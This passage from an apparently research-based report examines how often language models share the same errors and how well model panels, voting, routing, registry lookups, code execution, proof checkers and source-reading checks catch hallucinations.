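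The test detected 71% to 98% of the errors that two models' yes-or-no answers shared, depending on the dataset. Much of this success came from the models' tendency to say "yes" to almost anything, which leads to many contradictions. After correcting for this, the test detected 30% to 78%. With the same correction, 8% to 37% of what both models accepted on three of the datasets was false, but the test could establish only a minimum of 2% to 11%.

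A badly made pair can also produce a false alarm, because if both claims are true, two models that accept both are right. The test can show that two models share errors, but a low score doesn't show that they are right when they agree.

### Evidence that other models catch confident errors

Tan and colleagues found much less overlap than in the results so far, which suggest that another developer's model adds little. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample. A user who compared the two models would have had a good chance of noticing the errors on the other 90%.

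They also tested which models made the best checkers for Qwen2.5-7B. A classifier that used only Qwen2.5-7B's internal state scored an AUROC of 0.825 at detecting the model's self-consistent errors on science questions.

| Second model added | Same family (Qwen) | Different family (Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0.836 | 0.845 |
| 70 or 72 billion parameters | 0.869 | 0.879 |

Changing the checker's model family raised the score by about 0.01, while choosing a much larger checker raised it by more than 0.03. This fits the finding that a checker's accuracy matters more than its family.

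*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses a method that, unlike these classifiers, needs no labelled examples. A second model reads the first model's answer without generating any text, and the method records the probability it gives each word or word fragment. Surprise is measured as the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities. If the second model gives the two parts of an answer probabilities of 50% and 2%, the mean is 10% and the surprise is 10. In one example, Llama-3-8B confidently answers that the US entered the Second World War in 1942, but Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability, which flags the answer as a likely error.

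On multiple-choice exam questions, this measure averaged an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. It could work well between models of equal size, scoring 0.90 when Qwen2.5-7B checked OLMo-7B, while OLMo's own uncertainty was no better than chance. It also worked within a family, scoring 0.84 when Qwen2.5-7B checked a much smaller Qwen model.

Results were mixed on trivia questions. Qwen2.5-7B's surprise at Llama-3-8B's answers scored 0.77, compared with 0.89 for Llama's surprise at its own answers. A model's own probabilities may already show when it is unsure, so a second model adds most when the first is confidently wrong. All seven models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and small models make many errors that other small models can catch.

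This method can't flag an error that both models share, because the second model will also treat the wrong answer as likely. Its success shows that many errors are not shared, but a substantial minority could still be.

### Why the figures differ

These studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest, because they count different things. The table's rates among all questions come from the study by Kim and colleagues, as quoted by Gorbett and colleagues.

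| Models | Question format | Measured among | Same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | Four options | Questions both got wrong | 60% |
| Helm leaderboard | Four options | All questions | 9.2% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | Mostly ten options | Questions both got wrong | 42% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | Mostly ten options | All questions | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 with three Claude models | Four options | Questions both got wrong | 50–71% |
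| 15 open models, read by classifiers | True or false | False claims | about 9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B with Llama 3.1 70B | Open-ended | Qwen's self-consistent errors | 9.6% |

Which of the two leaderboards has more shared mistakes depends on the measure. Pairs of models on Helm were more likely than pairs on the other leaderboard to agree when both were wrong, but they were both wrong much less often, so they gave the same wrong answer to fewer questions overall.

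Suppose model A gets 200 of 1,000 four-option questions wrong, and a stronger model B gets 100 wrong. Both are wrong on 60 questions, and they choose the same wrong option on 36 of those. The two models then agree on 60% of the questions both got wrong, but B repeats only 18% of A's errors, and the shared wrong answers cover 3.6% of all questions. If B gives the same wrong answer in every sample on only half of those 36 questions, it consistently repeats 9% of A's errors. The overlap reported for the same two models could therefore be 60% or 9%, depending on how it is measured.

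For someone using B to check A, the 18% is the most useful figure because it is the share of A's errors that B would confirm. The 60% excludes the questions B gets right, where a checker helps most.

How often models share a wrong answer also depends on the question format. Two models that misjudge a true-or-false claim necessarily give the same wrong answer. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, and its author may have chosen them to be tempting. On an open-ended question, such as a date of birth, two models that are guessing will rarely give the same answer, so a match suggests that they have learned the same thing. Most hallucinations occur in open-ended writing, so multiple-choice studies probably overstate how often models invent the same falsehood.

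Models can also fail on the same question but give different answers, in which case comparing the answers still reveals an error. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering test, found a 61.6% overlap between the questions on which Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet hallucinated, and a 65.8% overlap for DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5's errors were more distinct, though it also made fewer of them, which left fewer that could overlap.

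The highest correlations come from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because if three sensible forecasters each give an event a 10% chance and it happens, all three are wrong in the same direction without having held a false belief. These correlations are therefore a poor guide to hallucinations about settled facts.

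### Invented software names

Invented software packages are a good test of whether models share open-ended errors, because a model can write any name. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) studied code in the programming language Rust, where packages are called crates. About 22% of the crates mentioned by six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, did not exist.

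Nearly half of these were real names in the wrong place. Rust's standard library contains modules, such as "thread", and the models often referred to a module as if it were a separate crate. Of the misused module names, 55% came from more than one model, compared with only 25% of the other invented names. One would expect this if models share a confusion about real names but differ when they make names up.

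However, the 55% may be too high. The most frequent names include "trefcell" and "tu32", which look like the Rust names RefCell and u32 with a stray letter in front. The program that extracted the names from the code probably introduced these errors, and it would make the same mistake with every model.

Churilov measured the overlap between two models' invented Python and JavaScript package names by dividing the number both invented by the number either invented. The average was 0.22. If two models invent equally many names, each shares about 36% of its invented names with the other. All five models invented the same name in only 104 of 2,282 cases.

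Having the same developer made no visible difference to the overlap here. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an overlap of 0.18, below the average. The highest overlap, 0.34, was between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, from different companies in different countries. Haiku would have been about as useful as Gemini for checking Sonnet's package names.

### Possible causes

It is well established that models share errors, but the reasons are unclear. The most obvious candidate is shared training data, since all the large developers collect text from the public web. Churilov suggests that tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name, which several models then learn as the real one. Models may also overextend a naming convention. For example, the web framework Ember has parts with names like "@ember/service", and models try to install these as separate packages. Both explanations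 are plausible, but testing them would require training models on different data and comparing their errors, which none of these studies did.

When thousands of web pages repeat a false belief, models from every developer are likely to learn it, because their training data overlaps. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, pairs of models jointly accepted 21% of the false claims in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. But the rate was almost the same, 20.7%, on a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, where such misconceptions should matter little. The difficulty of the questions could explain both results, but Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

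Models may also pick up errors from each other, either because a developer trains on another model's answers or because text written by models has spread across the web. The most striking hint comes from Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, two models on the Helm leaderboard. When both were wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Such close agreement is hard to explain by similar web data and suggests a direct connection, but this is one pair out of thousands.

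Older evidence also fits this explanation. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), models wrote questions about things they had made up, and other models tried to answer them. Thirteen models from four families picked the intended answer 54% of the time on average. Even large models from before ChatGPT could not do this, but some small recent models could, even without post-training. The cause may be something in the newer pretraining data, such as text written by other models. But longer questions were easier to answer, so the newer models may instead have been better at picking up clues in the wording.

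Similar post-training may also lead models to share mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. In an analysis they describe as preliminary, they also found signs that a different type of neural network may not be enough to make a model's errors different.

### What shared errors do to published hallucination rates

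Errors that a grading model shares with the model it grades make published hallucination rates too low, and they can distort comparisons between models. Suppose 10% of an older model's claims are false and the grader accepts 40% of those false claims. The measured hallucination rate is then 6%. Suppose 5% of a newer model's claims are false, but its errors are more like the grader's, so the grader accepts 60% of them. The measured rate is then 2%. It has fallen by two thirds, although the true rate has fallen by only half.

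This could well happen in practice, because more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. A grader can also be biased in the other direction, marking a true claim as false because its own answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key for others. The grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

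Using a grader from another developer doesn't fully solve the problem. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key, and every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B right 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B right 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, scored with an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 51%.

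This bias has much less effect on tests with reference answers, such as SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience, because the grader only has to compare two answers. It has more effect on hallucination rates for long answers, where the grader must judge whether each claim is true without a reference answer, though web search helps. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of grader and model against known answers.

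## How much a panel of models can add

Any two models share some errors, so a user might put a question to a larger panel, such as nine models from seven developers, and take a majority vote. An old theorem about juries suggests that such a panel would almost always be right if its members' mistakes were unrelated. In tests on language models, a vote usually beats the panel's average member but ties with or loses to its best one.

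### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the theorem in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes it as the first and simplest of its kind. It applies when a group chooses between two options by majority vote, each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing the right one, and the voters err independently. If *p* is above 50%, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows. With *p* at 80%, a majority vote of three is right 89.6% of the time and a majority vote of nine 98.0%. If *p* is below 50%, adding voters makes the group less likely to be right. With *p* at 40%, a majority vote of nine is right only 27% of the time.

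Voters are independent only if one voter getting a question wrong makes it no more likely that another does too. Models on a panel don't meet this condition because they share errors, even though they never see each other's answers.

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* (2016) that voters' independence is fundamentally in tension with their competence. Language models are a good example, because the models on a panel all become competent by training on a large part of the public web, and this shared training makes them less independent.

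### The effective number of votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independence a panel loses, using a formula from survey sampling. With *k* models and a mean error correlation of φ across all pairs:

effective number of votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The formula for the effective number of votes comes from comparing the variances of two averages. A model scores 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, as in the two-checker formula of Gorbett and colleagues. If these scores have variance σ², the average score of *k* equally correlated models has variance σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)/*k*, and that of *m* independent models has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives this number.

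Kohli's nine models had a mean error correlation of 0.391, so they had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. As *k* grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/φ, about 2.6 here. The table shows how quickly it nears that limit and how many effective votes lower correlations would give.

| Models on the panel | φ = 0.391 | φ = 0.20 | φ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
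| 5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| No limit | 2.6 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

Five models with an error correlation of 0.20 have more effective votes than any number of models with an error correlation of 0.391. But the formula measures only how much the errors overlap, so nine inaccurate models with unrelated errors would have nine effective votes.

Models' errors can be even more correlated than this. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had three models decide how bets on real events had turned out. Each was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but the actual vote was right 82.9% of the time. The error correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, so the three models provided only 1.3 to 1.5 effective votes.

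### Nine models against their best member

Kohli's panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The members averaged 67.5%, the best of them (Qwen3-32B) scored 71.8%, and the panel's vote scored 72.0%.

Kohli estimated how independent voters would have scored by simulating votes in which each model kept its own pattern of errors but erred separately from the others. The simulated votes were right about 94% of the time. The table includes three further tests of the same nine models. In one, the models picked the likelier explanation of an event, and in another, RewardBench, they picked the better of two responses.

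| | Effective votes | Best member | Panel | Independent voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, another source | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Likelier explanation | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

Giving more weight to the votes of the more accurate models raised the main score only from 72.0% to 72.2%, even though setting the weights required an answer key. Removing a model from the panel helped more often than not. The panel scored 1.3 points higher without Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o. Having the models reason step by step raised the error correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's score to 69.2%.

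All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 main items and were right on 90.9% of those. When they disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time, so unanimity is a useful sign that an answer is right. But 9.1% of the unanimous answers were still wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the models' errors had been independent.

Some of these errors are debatable. The "right" answer to each sentence pair was the majority choice of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately took a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, so a model could be marked wrong for siding with a large minority. The models also called too many pairs contradictions. On the items that all nine models got wrong, about half of the wrong answers were "contradiction", though it was the right answer for only a sixth of all items. The models may have understood "contradiction" more broadly than the annotators did,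 which is different from sharing a false belief about the world.

However, the contested items don't seem to explain the low number of effective votes. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel had 2.67 effective votes. On RewardBench, which has fixed answers, it had even fewer than on the main set. This is strong evidence that these models' errors overlap heavily. The 22-point shortfall on the main test is a less reliable guide to questions with clear answers; on RewardBench, the shortfall was about seven points.

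### The all-wrong rate

The correlation between models' errors does not determine the most that a panel could achieve. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, used the all-wrong rate for this, which is the share of questions that every model in a pool gets wrong. A vote returns one of the members' answers, and so does a router, a program that picks one model for each question. If every member is wrong, neither can be right. This gives two simple results:

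highest possible accuracy = 1 − all-wrong rate

highest possible gain over the best member = best member's error rate − all-wrong rate

The limit does not cover methods that can produce a new answer, such as a debate in which the models revise their work.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on the mathematics set MATH-500. On the 330 questions that every model answered, the all-wrong rate (the share that every model got wrong) was 5.2%. The best single model got 16.4% wrong, so a perfect router, which always picks a correct model when there is one, could have gained 11.2 percentage points. The all-wrong rate rests on only 17 questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. The rate is probably lower for the strongest systems, because Chen left out models' dedicated reasoning versions.

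The format of the questions made a large difference. For each of 130 graduate-level science questions with four options, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. Chen then removed the options and had 18 models write their own answers. All 18 were wrong on ten of the 79 questions that could be fully graded, or 12.7%. Five models graded the answers by majority vote. The all-wrong rate would have been 24.1% if a right answer had needed approval from all five graders, and 3.8% if it had needed approval from only one. The smaller pool may explain part of the increase from zero, since adding models cannot raise the all-wrong rate.

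A model that guesses on a four-option multiple-choice question has a 25% chance of being right, so in a large panel at least one model will usually be right by luck. If 18 models all guessed at random, they would all be wrong only 0.6% of the time. A low all-wrong rate on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the panel can answer the questions without guessing.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions, without internet access. Individual models scored from 57.7% to 90.5%, much better than chance. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, from which the researchers conclude that the models collectively know the answer. But if all 15 had guessed at random, at least one would have been right on about 98.7% of the questions, so the 98.4% does not show how much more the group knew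 than its best member.

Some questions that every model gets wrong are also faulty. Of the five that all 15 models missed, Manrique and colleagues describe one as ambiguous and another as a matter of contested doctrine. A third depended on a document that the models did not receive. In the other two, the right option was "both" or "none".

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) found a similar problem in medicine. Twelve models all missed 107 of 3,076 exam questions, or 3.5%. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer. When the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 check the answer key, it flagged the key as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions. If all 65 flags were correct, the twelve models were all wrong on only about 1.4% of the exam questions. But Claude may make the same errors as the twelve models, in which case it would wrongly flag correct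 answers in the key. No clinician reviewed these questions, so the true rate could lie anywhere between the two figures.

### Why pairwise correlation cannot reveal it

Two panels can have identical correlations between every pair of models but different all-wrong rates. In the example below, adapted from Chen's proof, each panel has three models, A, B and C, and answers four questions.

| | Wrong in panel 1 | Wrong in panel 2 |
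|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | none | A, B and C |
| Question 2 | A and B | A |
| Question 3 | A and C | B |
| Question 4 | B and C | C |

In both panels, each model is wrong on two of the four questions, and each pair is wrong together on one. Unrelated errors would overlap this often, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the all-wrong rate is 0% in panel 1 and 25% in panel 2, so it can't be worked out from the correlations alone.

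The panel with the lower all-wrong rate does much worse in a vote. If two wrong models always outvote a right one, panel 1 gets only question 1 right and scores 25%, while panel 2 gets the other three right and scores 75%. Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, gives a formula that explains this. For three models, it amounts to:

share of votes that are wrong = 3 × average share that a pair both get wrong − 2 × all-wrong rate

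Adding the three pairs' shared error rates counts a question once if exactly two models miss it and three times if all three do, so the formula subtracts the two extra counts. The vote is therefore wrong on 3 × 25% − 0 = 75% of questions for panel 1 and 75% − 50% = 25% for panel 2. If the pairs overlap equally, a vote does better when the shared errors fall on the same few questions, because it gets each of those questions wrong only once. A low rate of all three models being wrong helps only a method that can identify which model is right.

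In practice, correlation-based estimates of the all-wrong rate were too low. Chen fitted a standard statistical model to the correlations among the 67 models. It predicted a rate of 2.1% on MATH-500, but the actual rate was 5.2%. The gap grew with the size of the pool, as we would expect if every model gets certain questions wrong. Suppose every model fails on 5% of questions, and each errs independently on 20% of the rest. The all-wrong rate would then be 8.8% for two models, 5.8% for three and 5.0% for five, and adding more models would hardly lower it.

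### Why votes lose to the best member

On the Colombian law questions, a vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, which beat 11 of them but fell short of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues attribute the shortfall to shared errors, since models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Differences in ability must also have contributed. The models averaged about 75%, and the many that were much weaker than Gemini could outvote it when it was right.

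Donghwan Kim tested how often a vote among three models beats the strongest of the three, using every possible trio from pools of 20 to 30 models. The vote beat the strongest member in only 9.95% of trios on general knowledge questions, 4.68% on questions about popular misconceptions and 0.61% on questions about supplied documents. On average, the vote scored three to seven points lower than the strongest member, even though every trio had another member that was right on at least one question the strongest one missed. These figures include many trios that nobody would choose, such as one strong model with two weak ones, so they are a poor guide to how a carefully chosen panel would perform.

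A router could in theory avoid this problem by sending each question to the model most likely to get it right. Chen tried four routers on a pool of 15 models, and none reliably beat the best model in the pool. One router, GPT-5-mini, received a summary of every model's strengths with each question, and it sent every question to the model with the best overall score. The wording of a question apparently gives little indication of which strong model will fail on it.

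### Panels chosen for diversity

Choosing panel members whose errors differ helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose them without an answer key. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a compression program. Two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together, so the reduction in size measures how similarly two models write. They removed the part of this similarity that text length and the characters used could explain.

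They took the 200 most diverse panels by this measure, out of about 500,000 possible panels of five, and compared them with panels of similar accuracy on ten benchmarks. A panel answered if at least three members agreed, and otherwise abstained. The table gives averages per 100 questions for this rule and for a stricter one that requires all five members to agree.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
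|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse panels, three of five agree | 72.4 | 11.4 | 16.1 |
| Comparison panels, three of five agree | 71.6 | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| Diverse panels, all five agree | 28.0 | 1.4 | 70.6 |
| Best member of the diverse panels | 84.7 | 15.3 | – |

The diverse panels gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more right answers on nine. This consistency is better evidence than a large gain on a single benchmark would be, but the improvement is small. The panels averaged 1.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, or 0.9 fewer if we exclude Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark.

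Diversity did not make these panels better than their best member. They gave about four fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the best member, but also 12 fewer right ones. The vote is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a right one does good. Letting the most common answer win, even with only two votes, raised the panels' accuracy to 78.1%, still below the best member's 84.7%.

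Other studies found panels that beat their best member, but they picked those panels after seeing the results. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of bioengineering knowledge, the best panel of five scored 92.5% and the best single model 90.0%, a gap of about nine questions out of 359. That panel included a model with only 0.8 billion parameters. Its votes may have complemented the others', but a search through many combinations will also find some that did well by luck. On new questions, the same panel would probably beat the best single model by less.

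Chen made a fairer comparison using six models of similar accuracy. A vote among three different models scored 2.7 points higher on average than a combination of three answers from the best one. The different models' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from one model. On mathematics, where different models' errors were more alike, the advantage was two points and could have been due to chance.

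### When a panel is worth its cost

Voting is most useful when the user does not know which model is best. Members of the diverse panels averaged 65.5%, while taking the most common answer scored 78.1%, so voting was much better than picking a member at random. But a few hundred questions with known answers are often enough to identify a strong model, and using that model alone is cheaper and usually more accurate. The user can also measure the all-wrong rate on those questions. If the best model is wrong on 6% of them and all the models are wrong together on 4%, no vote or router can beat the best model by more than two points.

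A panel of three to five models can add a percentage point or two of accuracy if the models are about equally accurate and make different errors. Larger panels cost more and add little. In the medical study, a vote of all twelve models scored 88.0%, slightly below the best single model's 88.3%, and cost 10.2 times as much. The best panel of four, again picked after the fact, scored 89.4% at 3.1 times the single model's cost.

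That multiple amounts to little money. The best single model answered all 3,076 questions for $5.92, so the panel of four cost about $12 more and got about 34 more questions right, or roughly 37 cents for each extra right answer. That would be a low price for a right answer to a medical question. It is harder to know in advance which four models to choose.

A user can also save money by consulting a stronger model only when a cheaper one gives inconsistent answers. Chen had GPT-5-nano answer each question five times and sent the question to Claude Opus 4.8 when the answers disagreed too much. For the same money, this was 11 points more accurate than choosing which questions to send at random. This method does not help when the cheaper model repeats the same wrong answer every time.

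Panels can also show which answers need checking. Looking up every item on which Kohli's nine models disagreed would have meant checking 68% of the items and would have found 90% of the panel's errors, compared with 68% of the errors if the same number of items had been checked at random. Checking disagreements would have missed the other 29 errors, because all nine models gave the same wrong answer on those items.

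## Checks that use evidence from outside the models

When nine models give the same wrong answer, as Kohli's did on 29 items, a tenth may well give it too. A lookup can reveal such an error because its result depends on what is in a database or on a page, not on what the models have learned. It is less useful the more its failures overlap with the models' own. Suppose a panel of models agrees on a false answer for 3% of claims. If a lookup misses 10% of false claims, whether or not the panel agrees on them, only 0.3% of all claims remain false and unnoticed. But if the panel learned those falsehoods from web pages that the search also returns, the lookup might miss 60% of them, leaving 1.8%.

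### Looking up a name

The simplest outside check is to look up whether a named thing exists. In the package study, Churilov sent each package name to the public registries, which return the code 200 if the package exists and 404 if it doesn't. He counted any other response, such as a server error, as unknown, so that a network fault could not make a real package look invented. The check took 14,821 requests over two rounds, each lasting less than an hour and a half.

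Comparing models can miss the 104 names that all five of his models invented, whereas a registry lookup would have rejected every one.

A lookup can raise a false alarm if it uses the wrong name. Of the 127 names shared by all five models on Churilov's earlier list, 26 were the correct names to use in import statements, but the packages were registered under different names.

It can also approve a dangerous package, because it establishes only that the name exists. An attacker can find out which names models tend to invent and register malware under them, a tactic called slopsquatting. Churilov found that people had registered about 1% of the invented names within six months, one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Because attackers can register a name after models start inventing it, a package that is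 only a few days old deserves suspicion.

### Running code

A registry lookup does not check how the code uses a package. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) checked whether models' code installed, imported or used something that doesn't exist. The most common of the three errors was calling a nonexistent function or using a nonexistent option. One of their examples is a call to "read_jsonl" in pandas, a popular Python package for handling data. The name is plausible, but pandas has no such function.

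Running the program on some input data exposes this error at once. The line that uses "read_jsonl" fails with an error message, even if every model accepts the name as valid.

But Python reports a missing function only when it reaches the line that calls it. If that line handles a rare case that the test data doesn't include, the program appears to work. A program can also run without errors and give the wrong result. Suppose a model treats every fourth year as a leap year. Its program will wrongly count 1900 as one, and if the model also writes the tests, their expected results will contain the same mistake and the program will pass. To catch the mistake, the expected results have to come from somewhere else, such as a published calendar.

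Fan and colleagues used a language model with web search to check each response for the three kinds of invention. They did not run the code they collected, so their figures don't show how many errors a test run would have caught.

### Checking a formal proof

A proof checker gives the strongest guarantee of any of these methods, but for the narrowest range of claims. Someone writes a statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. The checker tests whether each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules, then accepts the proof or reports where it fails. If a proof has a gap that every model overlooks, the checker still rejects it.

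A proof checker such as Lean can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone tries to prove that a program sorts lists correctly with the statement "the output is always in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The statement also needs to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Definitions can cause similar errors. In Lean, 3 − 5 is 0 for natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may change meaning.

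A person therefore still has to read the formal statement and any unproved assumptions, though these are usually much shorter than the proof. It may help to have several instances translate the statement and compare their versions, but they could all leave out the same condition. Most claims in a biography or a news summary, such as where a politician was born, can't be checked by formal proof.

### Reading sources

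The way to check most factual claims is to find a source and read it. HalluHard is a demanding test of how well models do this. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each in law, research and medicine and 200 in coding. The research questions come from scientific papers published by 2023, half of them little cited and half very well known. The medical questions come from published guidelines. Another language model asks a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation has three turns. The instructions require the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims.

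The researchers took 100 of the opening questions in each of three fields, law, research and medicine, and checked up to five claims from each answer. Their GPT-5-mini judge searches the web for the cited source in up to five rounds and can read full web pages and PDFs. It then decides whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination.

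The table gives results for some of the strongest models tested. They date from late 2025, so newer models may do better.

| | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% | 46.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% | 84.1% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% | 85.9% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% | 31.7% |
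| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% | 61.9% |

Search greatly lowered hallucination rates in research and medicine, especially for Claude. The rates rose by two or three points for GPT-5.2 in law and Claude in coding, which could be chance. More reasoning did not make up for a lack of evidence. Without search, Claude's rate on legal questions was about 45% at low, medium and high effort.

These rates aren't directly comparable to the much lower rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2 with browsing (0.8% of claims), because they measure something different. HalluHard's questions cover deliberately obscure material, and a true statement with the wrong source attached counts as a hallucination. Claims without a citation are left out, so a false statement with no source doesn't lower a model's score. The average in the last row also mixes two units, because the coding figure is the share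 of responses with at least one invention and the others are shares of claims.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

In one of HalluHard's examples, a model cites the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". Every detail of the citation is correct, but the claim is wrong because, according to the paper, SimpleQA's questions must have answers that do not change over time. A check that only confirmed the paper's existence would have missed the error.

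Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure on research questions separately. Subtracting the claims with a bad reference from all hallucinated claims gives the share that cite a real source but aren't supported by it.

| Share of cited claims | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source missing or wrongly described | 28.1% | 6.4% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
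| Real source, claim not supported | 47.2% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 22.6% |
| Supported | 24.7% | 47.4% | 16.0% | 70.4% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. But it only slightly reduced how often GPT-5.2 cited real sources that didn't support its claims. With search on, a reader who looked up one of its references would nearly always find the paper, but would find support for the claim only about half the time.

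Part of the reason is that the models couldn't open PDF files, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model may have seen only an abstract or a search snippet when it described a paper's details. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedia pages, which are easier to read. So Claude's better score may be due as much to easier sources as to more careful reading.

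The judge makes mistakes too. Two postgraduate students checked about 120 claims by hand. The judge agreed with their joint verdict 97% of the time on whether the reference was right, but only 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the judgments about source support, so some cases were debatable. An error rate of 12% is large next to Claude's 29.6%, so the 29.6% could be several points too high or too low. But the error rate is too small to explain the gap of more than 50 points between Claude's results with and without search.

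Search also narrows the differences between models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* (2025), an AI-written summary of Google's FACTS tests, reports that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76%, 56% and 31% on closed-book questions, and 84%, 78% and 73% on a separate set of search questions. Because the questions differ, the increases don't measure what search adds. But the gap between the best and worst model fell from 46 points to 11, which suggests that what a model remembers matters much less once it can search. The best model still failed to answer about one in six search questions correctly.

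### How outside checks become dependent

Searching does not make two instances independent if they read the same page. Instances of one model tend to write similar queries, and a search engine will often give them the same results. If the top result has the wrong date, five instances may all report it, each with a citation, but their agreement rests on one piece of evidence. Five different pages may be no better if they all copied the date from the same original.

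What a model retrieves strongly affects whether it answers correctly. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a February 2026 test of six models with web search, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. For two weeks, the models answered 150 multiple-choice questions a day about BBC news reports in six languages. They were more likely to answer wrongly when they had retrieved a document that lacked the necessary facts. The test examined each model separately, but it suggests how one bad search result could mislead several instances at once. Using models from different developers may help, given how differently GPT-5.2 and Claude chose their sources in HalluHard.

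Models can also misread the same page in the same way. Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* tested this in September 2026 with pages that lacked a requested fact but contained something similar. For example, a page might give a product's old price but not the current one, or name a fact-checker but not the author. The right response was to leave the field empty, but sixteen models filled it in 70.7% of the time on average. Adding an instruction to leave missing fields empty and not guess cut this to 20.2%.

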